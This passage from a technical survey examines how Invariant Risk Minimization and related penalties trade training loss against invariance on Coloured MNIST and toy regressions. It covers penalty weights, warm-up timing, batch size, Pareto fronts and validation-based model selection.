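$$H(Y \mid \Phi(X)) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; X \mid \Phi(X))$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label, and $I$ is the information that the full input adds about the label once the invariant features are known. On Coloured MNIST, $I$ is about 0.21, the difference between 0.56 and 0.35. The increase in empirical risk therefore depends on how much information the spurious features add about the label beyond what the invariant features provide.

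The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on this task show the same pattern. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% limit for new images, so the network must have memorised some labels. A network trained by ERM on greyscale images, which contain no colour information, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRMv1 therefore lost 2.7 points more training accuracy than was necessary to ignore colour.

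### Why no finite weight is enough

A large enough penalty weight might seem to force the model to the invariant predictor despite this cost. To see why it doesn't, write $g^e$ for the derivative that IRMv1 squares in environment $e$. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \lambda (g^e)^2 = 2\lambda\, g^e\, \nabla_\theta\, g^e$$

At an invariant predictor, $g^e = 0$, so the penalty's gradient is zero however large $\lambda$ is, and only the gradient of the training risk remains. Unless that is also zero, a small step against it lowers the whole objective, so the invariant predictor is not the minimum.

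In the three-variable regression, the invariant predictor has weights $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$. The summed risk there has a slope of 0 in $a_1$ and −60 in $a_2$. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, raising $a_2$ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the risk by 0.59 and adds only 0.08 in penalty. Minimising the IRMv1 objective numerically for a range of weights, with exact expectations, gives the following path:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Summed risk | Summed penalty before weighting |
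| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ERM) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.769 | 3.3 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.457 | 10.4 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.918 | 0.235 | 18.4 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.115 | 23.8 | 0.00014 |
| 100,000 | 0.994 | 0.055 | 26.9 | 0.0000075 |
| Limit as $\lambda \to \infty$ | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Arjovsky and colleagues do say that the penalised solutions approach those of IRM only as $\lambda \to \infty$. The table shows how slow the approach can be, but this rate is a peculiarity of the example. The two ellipses on which $g^e = 0$ touch at the invariant predictor without crossing, so a model can move along their shared direction and hardly violate either condition. If $a_1$ adjusts as well as it can, the summed penalty is only $0.8\,a_2^4$, while the risk falls by about $60\,a_2$. Close to the invariant predictor, the optimiser therefore minimises approximately

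$$30 - 60\,a_2 + 0.8\,\lambda\, a_2^4$$

and the minimum lies at $a_2 \approx (18.75/\lambda)^{1/3}$. Reducing the weight on $X_2$ tenfold takes a penalty weight a thousand times as large.

If the curves cross at an angle, the penalty grows with the square of the distance and the approach is much faster. This happens in the two-bit version of the original Coloured MNIST, with environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) and squared loss. The weight on the colour bit is about $52/\lambda$ for large $\lambda$, or 0.05 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 0.005 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. An error that small would rarely matter in practice.

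Squaring the derivative partly causes the shortfall. Penalising the absolute value $|g^e|$ instead would keep a nonzero slope right up to the invariant predictor, and in the two-bit case a penalty weight of a little over 10 would hold the colour weight at exactly zero. But the absolute value has a kink at zero, so ordinary gradient descent tends to jump back and forth across it. The change also would not help in the three-variable regression, because $|g^e|$ itself grows only with the square of $a_2$ there.

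The table also shows that the penalty is a poor measure of distance from the invariant predictor. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the penalty is below 0.4% of its value at the ERM solution, yet the model keeps a quarter of ERM's weight on $X_2$. The ball construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues is a far more extreme case. It gives a predictor whose penalty is close to zero but which matches ERM's predictions on almost every example from a distant test environment.

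### Starting from the right answer

Chen and colleagues tested whether several objectives preserved an invariant predictor. They first trained a network by ERM on greyscale digits, so that it relied on shape. They then continued training on the coloured images with a penalty weight of 100,000. On the version with 10% label noise, the network lost its invariance under IRMv1, IGA and the combination of IRMv1 with V-REx, but kept it under V-REx alone. Under IGA, it also lost its invariance on the other versions they tried.

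The argument about finite weights implies only a small drift. In the two-bit model of that version, with environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) and squared loss, the penalised objective has a minimum near the invariant predictor, where the colour weight is only about 0.003 when $\lambda$ is 100,000. The network drifts further, so there are probably other causes too, such as finite samples or directions of movement that two bits cannot represent.

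The gradient of V-REx's penalty also vanishes when the risks are equal. Chen and colleagues think this may explain why V-REx stayed at the invariant starting point, but it is a disadvantage when training starts elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they kept the colour-flip rate of one Coloured MNIST environment at 10% and moved the other environment's rate closer to 10%. As the two environments became more alike, V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's. They attribute this to the variance penalty's weak gradient when the risks are nearly equal.

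### Opposed gradients

Two objectives conflict at a point if a small step that lowers one raises the other. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Chen and colleagues calculated it between the ERM gradient and the gradients of seven invariance objectives, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA, Fishr and the information bottleneck. They averaged it over the 50 epochs after an initial phase of ERM training, for each of several penalty weights. All seven gradients tended to have a low similarity with the ERM gradient, and Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict is a general feature of such methods.

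A similarity close to zero between the two gradients is weak evidence that the objectives oppose each other. Two unrelated directions in a space with many thousands of parameters are nearly at right angles, so the objectives can have a similarity close to zero because they concern different aspects of the model. The ERM gradient is also small after ERM training, so minibatch noise can dominate its direction.

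Some opposition is unavoidable in any case. Wherever training with a fixed $\lambda$ settles, the total gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R + \lambda \nabla P = 0$$

with $R$ for the summed risk and $P$ for the summed penalty. Unless both gradients are zero, they must point in exactly opposite directions, so a similarity of −1 is what a successful compromise looks like.

Elsewhere the gradients of the risk and the penalty may agree. In the three-variable regression with weights of 0.5 on both variables, their cosine similarity is 0.73. The model's output is too small in both environments, so raising the weights lowers both the risk and the penalty.

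The penalty's gradient can also point away from invariance for a while. At the ERM solution the risk gradient is zero, so the first step follows the penalty alone. In this example that step raises the weight on $X_2$ almost twice as much as the weight on $X_1$. IRMv1 tests the scale of the output, and the quickest way to reduce the penalty here is to enlarge the output slightly. The weight on $X_2$ starts to fall only after the scale is roughly right.

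### The Pareto front

A local measure of gradients does not show which compromises between training loss and penalty are possible, so Chen and colleagues treat the two as objectives to minimise together. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the loss and penalty values of all such models form the Pareto front. With the penalty on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis, the front slopes downwards because allowing a higher penalty permits a lower loss.

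Minimising $R + \lambda P$ means sliding a line with slope $-\lambda$ down towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching an attainable point. The last point it touches is on the Pareto front, so every row of the table above describes a Pareto-optimal rule. The front runs from ERM to the invariant predictor. It becomes vertical as it reaches zero penalty, so no finite $\lambda$ selects the invariant predictor here.

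A solution on the Pareto front is therefore not necessarily good, because the ERM solution is on it too. The practitioner still has to decide how much extra training loss to accept, and Chen and colleagues recommend strongly favouring the invariance objectives.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

A straight line can also miss parts of the front. Suppose that only three models are available:

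| Model | Training loss | Penalty | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 10 | $10\lambda$ |
| B | 6 | 6 | $6 + 6\lambda$ |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto optimal. B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.67, so no $\lambda$ selects B. B lies above the straight line between A and C, in a non-convex part of the front, where the weighted sum is always lower at a point on one side or the other. Minimising the loss with the penalty limited to 6 would select B.

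Kamath and colleagues' example, where a slight sampling error leaves only the zero predictor satisfying the scalar constraint, has a front of this kind. As $\lambda$ increases, the best model at first stays close to the invariant predictor. At a $\lambda$ of roughly 5,000, with risks and penalties summed, the best model abruptly becomes one that predicts almost zero. Predictors between these two would be optimal for some limit on the penalty, but no value of $\lambda$ selects them. A small change in $\lambda$ near this value can therefore make the resulting model useless.

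This limit concerns the global minimum of the objective. Gradient descent may stop at a local minimum, so a network that starts near the invariant predictor could remain there after the jump. Kamath and colleagues note that ordinary optimisers sometimes get stuck in local minima even in the two-bit problem, so they listed all the stationary points to draw the exact path.

It is less clear how often this matters for neural networks. Chen and colleagues argue that adding more penalties complicates the front and makes the desired model more likely to lie in a non-convex part. Their argument is plausible, but it is only about likelihood, and they do not map the front of a large network.

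### When the desired predictor is not on the front

In the two-bit example with environments (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4), the spurious and invariant predictors both have zero IRMv1 penalty, but the spurious one has a lower average training risk. The invariant predictor is therefore not on the Pareto front of training risk and penalty, and neither a perfect optimiser nor a limit on the penalty would lead to it.

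Giving the training environments different weights in ordinary training would not recover the invariant predictor, because another predictor has lower risk in both environments. The best predictor for the second environment alone, about $0.788X_1 + 0.074X_2$, has a risk of 0.323 in the first environment and 0.355 in the second, while the invariant predictor has a risk of 0.360 in both.

The invariant predictor minimises a weighted sum of the environments' risks only if negative weights are allowed. With weights of −0.34 on the first environment and 1.34 on the second, the sum equals the risk in an environment where the colour bit matches the label half the time, and there the invariant predictor has the lowest risk. Chen and colleagues use this connection, which goes back to work by Arjovsky and co-authors, to explain why they add V-REx, the variance of the risks, as a third objective. With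 this objective included, the spurious predictor no longer dominates.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the invariant predictor stays off the Pareto front when each environment's risk is a separate objective alongside the IRMv1 penalty. This is not true for squared loss. The spurious predictor's risk in the second environment is 0.434, above the invariant predictor's 0.360, so it does not dominate the invariant predictor, and neither does any other predictor with zero penalty.

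The trouble comes partly from weighting the two risks equally. If the second environment had more than about 62% of the weight in the training loss, the invariant predictor would have the lowest risk of the four solutions to the scalar constraint. But the training data give no reason to choose that weighting over an equal one.

### When the conflict disappears

All of these conflicts depend on the invariant features leaving some uncertainty about the label. If we remove the label noise from the three-variable regression, so that $Y = X_1$ exactly and $X_2 = Y + N_2$, the risk in each environment becomes

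$$R^e = (1 - a_1 - a_2)^2\sigma^2 + a_2^2$$

This is zero only for $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, so ERM now finds the invariant predictor without the penalty. The risk gradient is zero there, so every value of $\lambda$ gives the same answer. This predictor minimises both objectives, so no other linear rule is Pareto optimal.

The extra risk of the invariant rule grows gradually with the label noise. If the noise has variance $s$ in both environments, ERM puts a weight of $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$, and the invariant rule has an extra risk of $s^2/(s+1)$ per environment. The extra risk is 0.009 for $s = 0.1$ and 14.1 for $s = 15$.

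Coloured MNIST behaves similarly. With 25% label noise, dropping the colour costs 0.21 in cross-entropy and ten points of accuracy. With 5% label noise it costs 0.06 in cross-entropy and no accuracy at all, since the digit is then right 95% of the time, and following the digit whenever it disagrees with the colour is already the most accurate rule. Without label noise the cost is zero by either measure. (Cross-entropy approaches its minimum of zero only as the logits grow without limit, so training gets closer to the shared optimum but never quite reaches it.)

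Good OOD performance requires a sacrifice in ERM performance when spurious features add information about the label that the invariant ones lack, as they do in the standard version of Coloured MNIST, but not when the invariant features determine the label. On Ahuja and colleagues' version of the task without label noise, ERM did about as well as IRMv1 once it had enough data, which is consistent with this. The trade-off is often stated too broadly. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies for the view that the sacrifice is usually necessary, and *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* describes the trade-off as holding "in general".

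In their paper's closing dialogue, Arjovsky and colleagues similarly argue that if some available predictor has zero error in every environment, looking for zero training error also makes sense from the standpoint of invariance. They add that ERM would need data from many environments to succeed this way.

### Agreement without invariance

Many environments are needed because there may be more than one shared minimum. In the example that motivated the information bottleneck, the training loss and the penalty agree completely, but neither favours the right rule.

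With few examples and many parameters, the choice among such solutions may depend on which is simplest. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a regression on $2n$ inputs and only $n$ examples. The causes determine the label exactly, but the correct rule needs a coefficient vector with a norm of one million. Within a single environment, a rule based on the effects needs a norm of one millionth or less. A procedure that favours small coefficients will therefore tend to use the effects, even though there is no noise.

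Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which ordinary training fails even though the label has no noise. The label is $Y = \sin(X_1) + 1$, which does not depend on $X_2$. They drew 2,500 points from each of two training environments that cover different regions of the plane, trained a small network, and checked whether its predictions depended on $X_2$ where the environments' ranges of $X_1$ overlap.

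ERM's predictions did depend on it. When the training points came from two rectangles, IRMv1, V-REx and their sum recovered part of the correct pattern. With two Gaussian clusters, centred at (−0.9, −2.2) and (1, 2), all three failed badly, and only Chen and colleagues' optimiser came close. In the Gaussian version, $X_2$ is almost always negative in one environment and positive in the other, so, like the watermark in the earlier example, it lets a network learn a separate rule for each environment.

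A large network can also remove the conflict by memorising noisy labels. If its output equals the label on every training example, the training loss is zero, and so is the IRMv1 derivative for squared loss, $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$, when measured on those examples in each environment. The penalty then has no effect on what the network learned, whether it memorised the labels from the digit, the colour or anything else in the image. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that found IRM prone to this kind of overfitting in large networks.

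## How the result depends on the penalty weight and its timing

IRMv1's best-known result, an average test accuracy of 66.9% on Coloured MNIST, comes from one combination of settings. Arjovsky and colleagues ran each method ten times, and the standard deviation across runs was 2.5 percentage points for IRMv1, 0.6 for ERM and 0.4 for the network trained on greyscale images.

The paper doesn't state the penalty weight for this experiment, when training switched it on, or how either setting was chosen. For its regression simulations, it does report cross-validating $\lambda$ using the noisiest of the three training environments. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation, says the released code sets the weight to zero for a few iterations and then raises it to its full value in one step. The reimplementer had expected a gradual increase, and asked readers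 to report any hyperparameters that made training stable.

A later script built on the same code trains for 501 steps and raises the penalty weight to about 191,257 at step 190. The script is for a variant that infers the environments itself, so its numbers may differ from those of the original experiment. It gives the learning rate to 16 significant digits, which suggests that an automated search picked the settings.

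To gauge the strength of such a weight, we can reduce each image to the label its digit suggests, $D$, and the label its colour suggests, $C$, both coded as 1 or −1. Let the logit be $dD + cC$. With unlimited data and cross-entropy loss, ERM sets $d$ to 1.10 and $c$ to 1.73. The derivative that IRMv1 squares is then 0.058 in one training environment and −0.058 in the other, so the penalty is 0.0033 in each. Multiplied by 191,257, the penalty is about 640, while the training loss is 0.35. Right after the switch, the training loss therefore has almost no effect on how the network's parameters change.

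At the exact minimum of the IRMv1 objective in this two-feature model, the digit's coefficient overtakes the colour's at a $\lambda$ of about 22, far below the values used in practice. When the two features disagree, the classifier follows the colour below this $\lambda$ and the digit above it, so its accuracy in the test environment rises from 10% to 75%. Those larger values therefore probably have more to do with how networks train on limited data than with where the minimum lies.

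### A large weight at the start of training

A network's initial outputs are usually close to zero, which puts it near the null solution that always predicts zero and has no penalty. The training loss normally moves the network away from this solution, but a large penalty weight $\lambda$ can prevent that.

Consider a network that already reads the digit correctly and only has to become more confident. Its logit is $h$ for one label and $-h$ for the other, and it is right 75% of the time in both environments. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, the derivative in each environment is

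$$g(h) = h\,(\sigma(h) - 0.75)$$

The penalty $g^2$ is zero at $h = 0$, the null solution, and at $h = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, where the network's predicted probability matches its accuracy. Between these points, the network is underconfident and the penalty is positive, with a peak of 0.0041 near $h = 0.52$.

With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, this peak adds 41 to the objective in each environment, while getting past it lowers the training loss from 0.69 to 0.56. Gradient descent along this line would therefore stop at a logit of about 0.0002, or a probability of 50.005%. The barrier first appears at a $\lambda$ of about 16. On this line, any penalty weight large enough to make the objective favour the digit over the colour is also large enough to block a network that starts near zero.

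Accuracy depends only on the sign of the logit, so in exact arithmetic a network stuck at logits of magnitude 0.0002 would still classify 75% of images correctly. But this signal lowers the objective by only 0.000025 per environment, which weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or minibatch noise can easily outweigh.

A real network can change in many directions at once and may avoid the barrier. Still, the calculation shows why a warm-up is used. Training with little or no penalty first moves the outputs well away from zero, so the penalty must then act by changing which features the network uses. In the two-feature model, the ERM solution has a logit of 2.83 when digit and colour agree, far beyond the peak.

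Warm-up does not remove the null solution, which still has zero penalty after the switch to the larger weight. In Kamath and colleagues' example with slight sampling errors, the predictor that minimises the objective jumps to almost zero once the penalty weight is large enough. At that weight, a longer warm-up could at best leave the network in a better local minimum.

### A penalty that arrives too late

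Waiting longer creates a different problem, because the penalty shrinks as the network fits its training labels. For one example with label $y = \pm 1$ and logit $z$, define the margin as $m = yz$. It is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with confidence. If a number $w$ multiplies the logit, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-wm})$, and its derivative at $w = 1$ is

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^m}$$

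If every training example has the same margin, the average derivative has this value in every environment, and the penalty is its square.

| Margin | Size of the derivative | Penalty per environment | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.072 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 | 0.00005 |

A larger $\lambda$ does not make up for this once every margin is above about 1.28. The size of $m/(1+e^m)$ peaks there and then falls, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty further is to raise the margins. A larger weight therefore pushes the network harder towards more confidence in the labels it has already fitted, whatever features it used to fit them. This happens even when the weighted penalty is larger than the training loss. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, for example, the weighted penalty at a margin of 10 is about 0.002, which is still above the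 loss.

Memorising the training labels also removes the information that IRMv1 needs from the derivatives. For the colour-only rule, the derivatives have opposite signs in the two training environments, because the rule is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. Once a network has memorised every label, both derivatives are negative, and its training predictions no longer reflect the difference in how often colour predicts the label in each environment.

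Lin (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, argues on this basis that IRM turns into ERM when a network overfits. The paper's experiments support this, as IRM methods that worked well in the usual settings became much worse with a slightly larger network or less training data. As a remedy, Lin proposes estimating the penalty from a distribution over classifiers.

On Coloured MNIST, a quarter of the labels contradict the digit, so the network can reduce its training loss by memorising them. The switch therefore has to come after the network has left the region around zero but before it has fitted most of the noisy labels. The length of that interval depends on the learning rate, network size and the amount of data, so a warm-up of 190 steps in one program is a poor guide to the right length in another.

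### Searching over weight and warm-up together

The penalty weight and the length of the warm-up interact. A short warm-up may work with a moderate weight but fail with a large one, and a long warm-up may leave no weight that helps. Chen and colleagues plotted IRMv1's OOD accuracy on a modified Coloured MNIST over a grid of penalty weights and numbers of warm-up epochs. They conclude that reaching the best accuracy usually requires an exhaustive search. The penalty must be strong enough to enforce invariance but weak enough to let the network learn all the useful patterns.

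Searching over both the penalty weight and the warm-up length takes little compute for a small network on MNIST but a lot elsewhere. Five weights and five warm-up lengths make 25 combinations, or 250 training runs with ten repeats each. Adding a second penalty with five possible weights, as when IRMv1 is combined with V-REx, raises the total to 1,250 runs.

The search for $\lambda$ must also be repeated for each problem, because the same value can have different effects on different datasets. With squared loss, the right value depends on the units of the label. If the labels are lengths and are recorded in centimetres instead of metres, all labels and predictions become 100 times larger. The risk then grows by a factor of 10,000 and the squared derivative by a factor of 100 million, so $\lambda$ must be 10,000 times smaller to give the same solution.

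Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, but conventions for combining environments still differ. Arjovsky and colleagues sum both the risk and the penalty over environments. Chen and colleagues average the risk but sum the penalty, so their weight must be multiplied by the number of environments to match the original convention. With two environments, a weight of 100 becomes 200, which hardly matters in a search over powers of ten. With 100 environments, copying a published weight without checking the convention would make the penalty 100 times too strong or too weak.

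### The effect of batch size

The batch size influences how well the optimiser can measure the penalty in the first place. Take the colour-only rule on Coloured MNIST in the first training environment, and estimate its penalty by multiplying the average derivatives of two half-batches. The following table gives the spread of this estimate and how often it comes out negative, using a normal approximation:

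| Examples per environment in a batch | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Negative estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.0075 | 0.013 | 27% |
| 512 | 0.0075 | 0.0056 | 4% |
| 2,048 | 0.0075 | 0.0027 | below 0.01% |
| 25,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0008 | practically none |

With 128 examples, the noise is almost twice as large as the penalty. When the estimates from the two halves have opposite signs, a training step that lowers their product can make the true violation worse. These errors average out over many small steps, but a large $\lambda$ multiplies the noise along with the signal. The sample program by Arjovsky and colleagues mostly avoids this problem by using all 10,000 examples from each environment at every step.

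The upward bias from squaring a single minibatch derivative is a worse problem. For the digit-only rule, whose true penalty is zero, the bias is about $0.226/n$ with $n$ examples from each environment. The null solution has no bias, since its derivative is zero for every example. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and 128 examples per environment, the bias adds nearly 18 to the digit-only rule's objective, while its training loss is only 0.13 lower than the null solution's. The digit-only rule would need a batch of about 17,000 examples per environment to reach the lower objective. A small batch with a large penalty weight can therefore favour the null solution even after a good warm-up.

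The largest batch is not necessarily the best, though, because the IRMv1 objective can have several local minima, and some noise may help the optimiser leave a poor one. Batch size therefore needs to be tuned together with the weight, especially since changing it also changes the number of steps in a warm-up measured in epochs.

### Penalties that remove a shortcut and penalties that shrink it

Even when training reaches a sensible solution, that solution may retain some of the spurious feature. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) use Landau theory to study how much remains as $\lambda$ grows. This method from physics describes phase transitions, such as the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetisation, by expanding a system's energy in powers of a quantity that is small near the transition. Here the training objective takes the place of the energy,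 and the small quantity measures how much the model relies on a feature.

Their basic model predicts the label as $\beta X$ from a single feature $X$, with $\beta = w\theta$. The numbers $w$ and $\theta$ stand for the weights of two layers. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\kappa\beta^2 - 2a\beta + \mu\,(w^2 + \theta^2) + \gamma\,(\lambda_2 w^2 + \lambda_4\beta^2)\right]$$

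Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label in training, $\kappa$ is the curvature of the training loss, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments. Weight decay has coefficient $\mu$. The model includes two invariance penalties. The quadratic penalty's weight, $\lambda_2$, multiplies $w^2$, and the quartic penalty's weight, $\lambda_4$, multiplies $\beta^2 = w^2\theta^2$.

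At a minimum, the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $\theta$ are zero:

$$(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)\,w = \theta\,\big(a - (\kappa + \lambda_4\gamma)\beta\big), \qquad \mu\,\theta = w\,\big(a - (\kappa + \lambda_4\gamma)\beta\big)$$

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling $w\theta$ leaves an equation for $\beta$ alone, and its solution is

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left(|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)},\ 0\right)}{\kappa + \lambda_4\gamma}$$

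The quadratic penalty acts on the numerator, which reaches zero at a finite weight. The quartic penalty acts on the denominator, so it can make $\beta$ small but never zero. In one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues use $a = 0.5$, $\kappa = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$. With these values, the formula gives:

| Penalty weight | $\beta$ with the quadratic penalty only | $\beta$ with the quartic penalty only |
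| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

The difference arises when both layers have small weights. The benefit of using the feature, $a\,w\theta$, is then a product of two small numbers. A quadratic penalty is of the same order and can outweigh it, but a quartic penalty is a product of four small numbers and becomes negligible in comparison, so some use of the feature always gives a net benefit.

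IRMv1 belongs to the quartic group. With squared loss, and up to a constant factor, its penalty in environment $e$ is

$$\left(q_e\beta^2 - c_e\beta\right)^2 = c_e^2\beta^2 - 2c_eq_e\beta^3 + q_e^2\beta^4$$

where $c_e$ is the average of $XY$ and $q_e$ the average of $X^2$. Since $\beta$ is the product $w\theta$, the lowest term is already of fourth order in the weights. This fits the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, where the weight on colour falls in proportion to $1/\lambda$ but never reaches zero.

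Fishr is in the same group, and so is V-REx if a model that predicts nothing has the same risk in every environment. IGA and methods that force the average features to match across environments have a quadratic leading term.

The expansion also shows that IRMv1 and V-REx differ near the null solution. Under the same condition on the risks, the leading term for V-REx is proportional to the variance of $c_e$ across environments, which is zero for a feature whose link to the label is stable. For IRMv1, the leading term is proportional to the average of $c_e^2$, which is positive for any feature that predicts the label. IRMv1 therefore penalises both stable and spurious features when their coefficients are close to zero. Only the negative third-power term in $\beta$ brings the penalty back down as a stable feature's coefficient approaches its best value, $c_e/q_e$. This rise and fall is the same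 barrier as on the line from the null solution to the digit-only rule.

Wang and colleagues predict that, because of these higher-order terms, reliance on a feature may not fall steadily as IRMv1's penalty weight grows and may drop sharply at large weights. They observed non-monotonic paths in their simulations. A practitioner who tries only a few weights could easily misjudge the path, since a result at one weight doesn't show whether a slightly larger weight would help or hurt.

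### How far the Landau analysis reaches

A quadratic penalty is not automatically better. In the basic model, the feature disappears once $\lambda_2$ reaches

$$\frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}$$

and this threshold depends heavily on weight decay. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, it is 1.05 for $\mu = 0.2$, about 12.5 for $\mu = 0.02$ and 125 for $\mu = 0.002$. With little weight decay, the network can make $w$ small and $\theta$ large, which lowers the penalty without changing the prediction. A penalty on the weights of both layers, such as the leading term of IGA, closes this loophole.

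The same formula applies to stable features, which a quadratic penalty can also remove. A feature with $a = 0.5$ and a sensitivity $\gamma$ of 0.1 is kept up to a weight of 10.5, so any weight between 1.05 and 10.5 removes a shortcut with a sensitivity of 1 and keeps the stable feature. But the threshold also rises with $a$. If the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the stable feature does, as colour does on Coloured MNIST, the range of suitable weights is narrower and may not exist. A penalty that matches averages would also penalise a feature whose average differs between environments, even if its relation to the label is stable.

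Training time also matters near the threshold. Wang and colleagues measured recovery time, the number of gradient descent steps a small disturbance takes to shrink to a tenth of its size. For the parameters in the table and their step size of 0.03, the theory predicts about 935 steps at $\lambda_2 = 2$ but about 11,500 at $\lambda_2 = 1.1$, just above the threshold. A run that stops after a few thousand steps could still show a shortcut that longer training would have removed, and the practitioner might wrongly conclude that the weight was too small. Recovery time also peaks under IRMv1, but at a finite value.

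Wang and colleagues tested the predictions in two-layer linear models, in small networks with ReLU activations and in a task built from MNIST. The qualitative patterns carried over to the nonlinear networks, but the penalty weights at which reliance on the shortcut changed varied with the network. With 256 examples per environment, the penalties began to damage stable features at lower weights than with 8,192, probably because stable features appear to vary between environments in small samples.

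These are toy models, and the formula for $\beta$ is exact only for the one-feature model with squared loss and the two explicit penalties. For IRMv1 and the other published methods, the analysis describes behaviour only when the model's reliance on the feature is close to zero. It covers the state in which training settles, and deliberately leaves out how a network discovers features and how someone selects the final model. The theory can explain why raising IRMv1's weight brings diminishing returns, but it doesn't give a value of $\lambda$ for a real network or a rule for the length of the warm-up.

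### Shortcuts that carry meaning

The effect of the penalty weight is easier to isolate in text classification, where memorisation is less of a danger. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) freeze a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, and train only a linear layer on its 768 outputs. Their book-review task has 40,000 training examples per environment, far too many for a linear layer to memorise when a fifth of the labels are random noise. The penalty therefore cannot vanish as it does in a large network that fits every label.

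Most of the shortcuts are artificial. One version inserts an extra word before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matches the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none in the test environment. IRMv1 had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations of three datasets and three types of shortcut. On new data from the training environments, its accuracy was between 2.2 and 11.7 points lower than ERM's, as expected when a model ignores a useful pattern.

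An inserted word has no bearing on the content of a review, so a strong penalty can suppress it without much harm to anything else. Grunenwald and colleagues also tested actors' names as shortcuts, using the ActorCorr dataset, and found that meaningful features require careful calibration of the penalty weight. A likely reason is that a name can carry real information about a film as well as a spurious link to the label, and the frozen language model may encode both in the same outputs. The linear layer then cannot drop one without losing some of the other. If so, the weight that minimises reliance on the names may not maximise OOD accuracy, and a practitioner has to decide which to aim for before choosing $\lambda$.

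## Choosing the weight without data from the test environment

Practitioners normally choose $\lambda$ by training a model at each of several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data (examples kept out of training). On Coloured MNIST, this picks the wrong model if the validation images come from the training environments. Colour and label are linked in those images just as they are in the training images, so the colour-only rule scores 85% on them and the digit-only rule scores 75%. In the test environment, the colour-only rule scores only 10%.

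In the two-feature model, the classifier switches from colour to digit at a $\lambda$ of about 22, which lowers validation accuracy by ten points. Validation accuracy is therefore highest for penalty weights that are too small to help. Validation loss is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, because ERM minimises that loss.

A larger validation set makes the mistake more likely. With 100 images, the digit-only rule would score higher by luck about 3% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never would.

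### Three selection rules

According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), research on training across several environments had no common standard for training and evaluation before DomainBed, a software testbed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed and separated three selection rules that earlier papers had often used without distinguishing them:

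- **Training-environment validation.** Hold back part of each training environment, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that test examples follow a distribution similar to that of the training examples.
- **Leave-one-environment-out.** For each hyperparameter setting, train one model per training environment, each time leaving that environment out and measuring accuracy on it. Then retrain on all the environments with the setting that has the best average. This assumes that training and test environments come from one common distribution of environments, and that average performance is the goal.
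- **Test-environment validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. This is also known as oracle selection, because it uses data that the practitioner is not supposed to have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third rule a valid way to benchmark. When they use it, they evaluate each hyperparameter setting on the test environment only once, at the end of training.

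### What the rules select on Coloured MNIST

For each method they drew 20 random settings. For IRMv1, $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 and the warm-up from 1 to 10,000 steps. Each of the three Coloured MNIST environments served as the test environment in turn, with the other two for training. The July 2020 version of the paper gives these test accuracies, averaged over three repeats of the whole study:

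| Selection rule | Method | Colour matches label in 90% of test images | In 80% | In 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-environment validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| | IRMv1 | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| | IRMv1 | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| Test-environment validation | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
| | IRMv1 | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |

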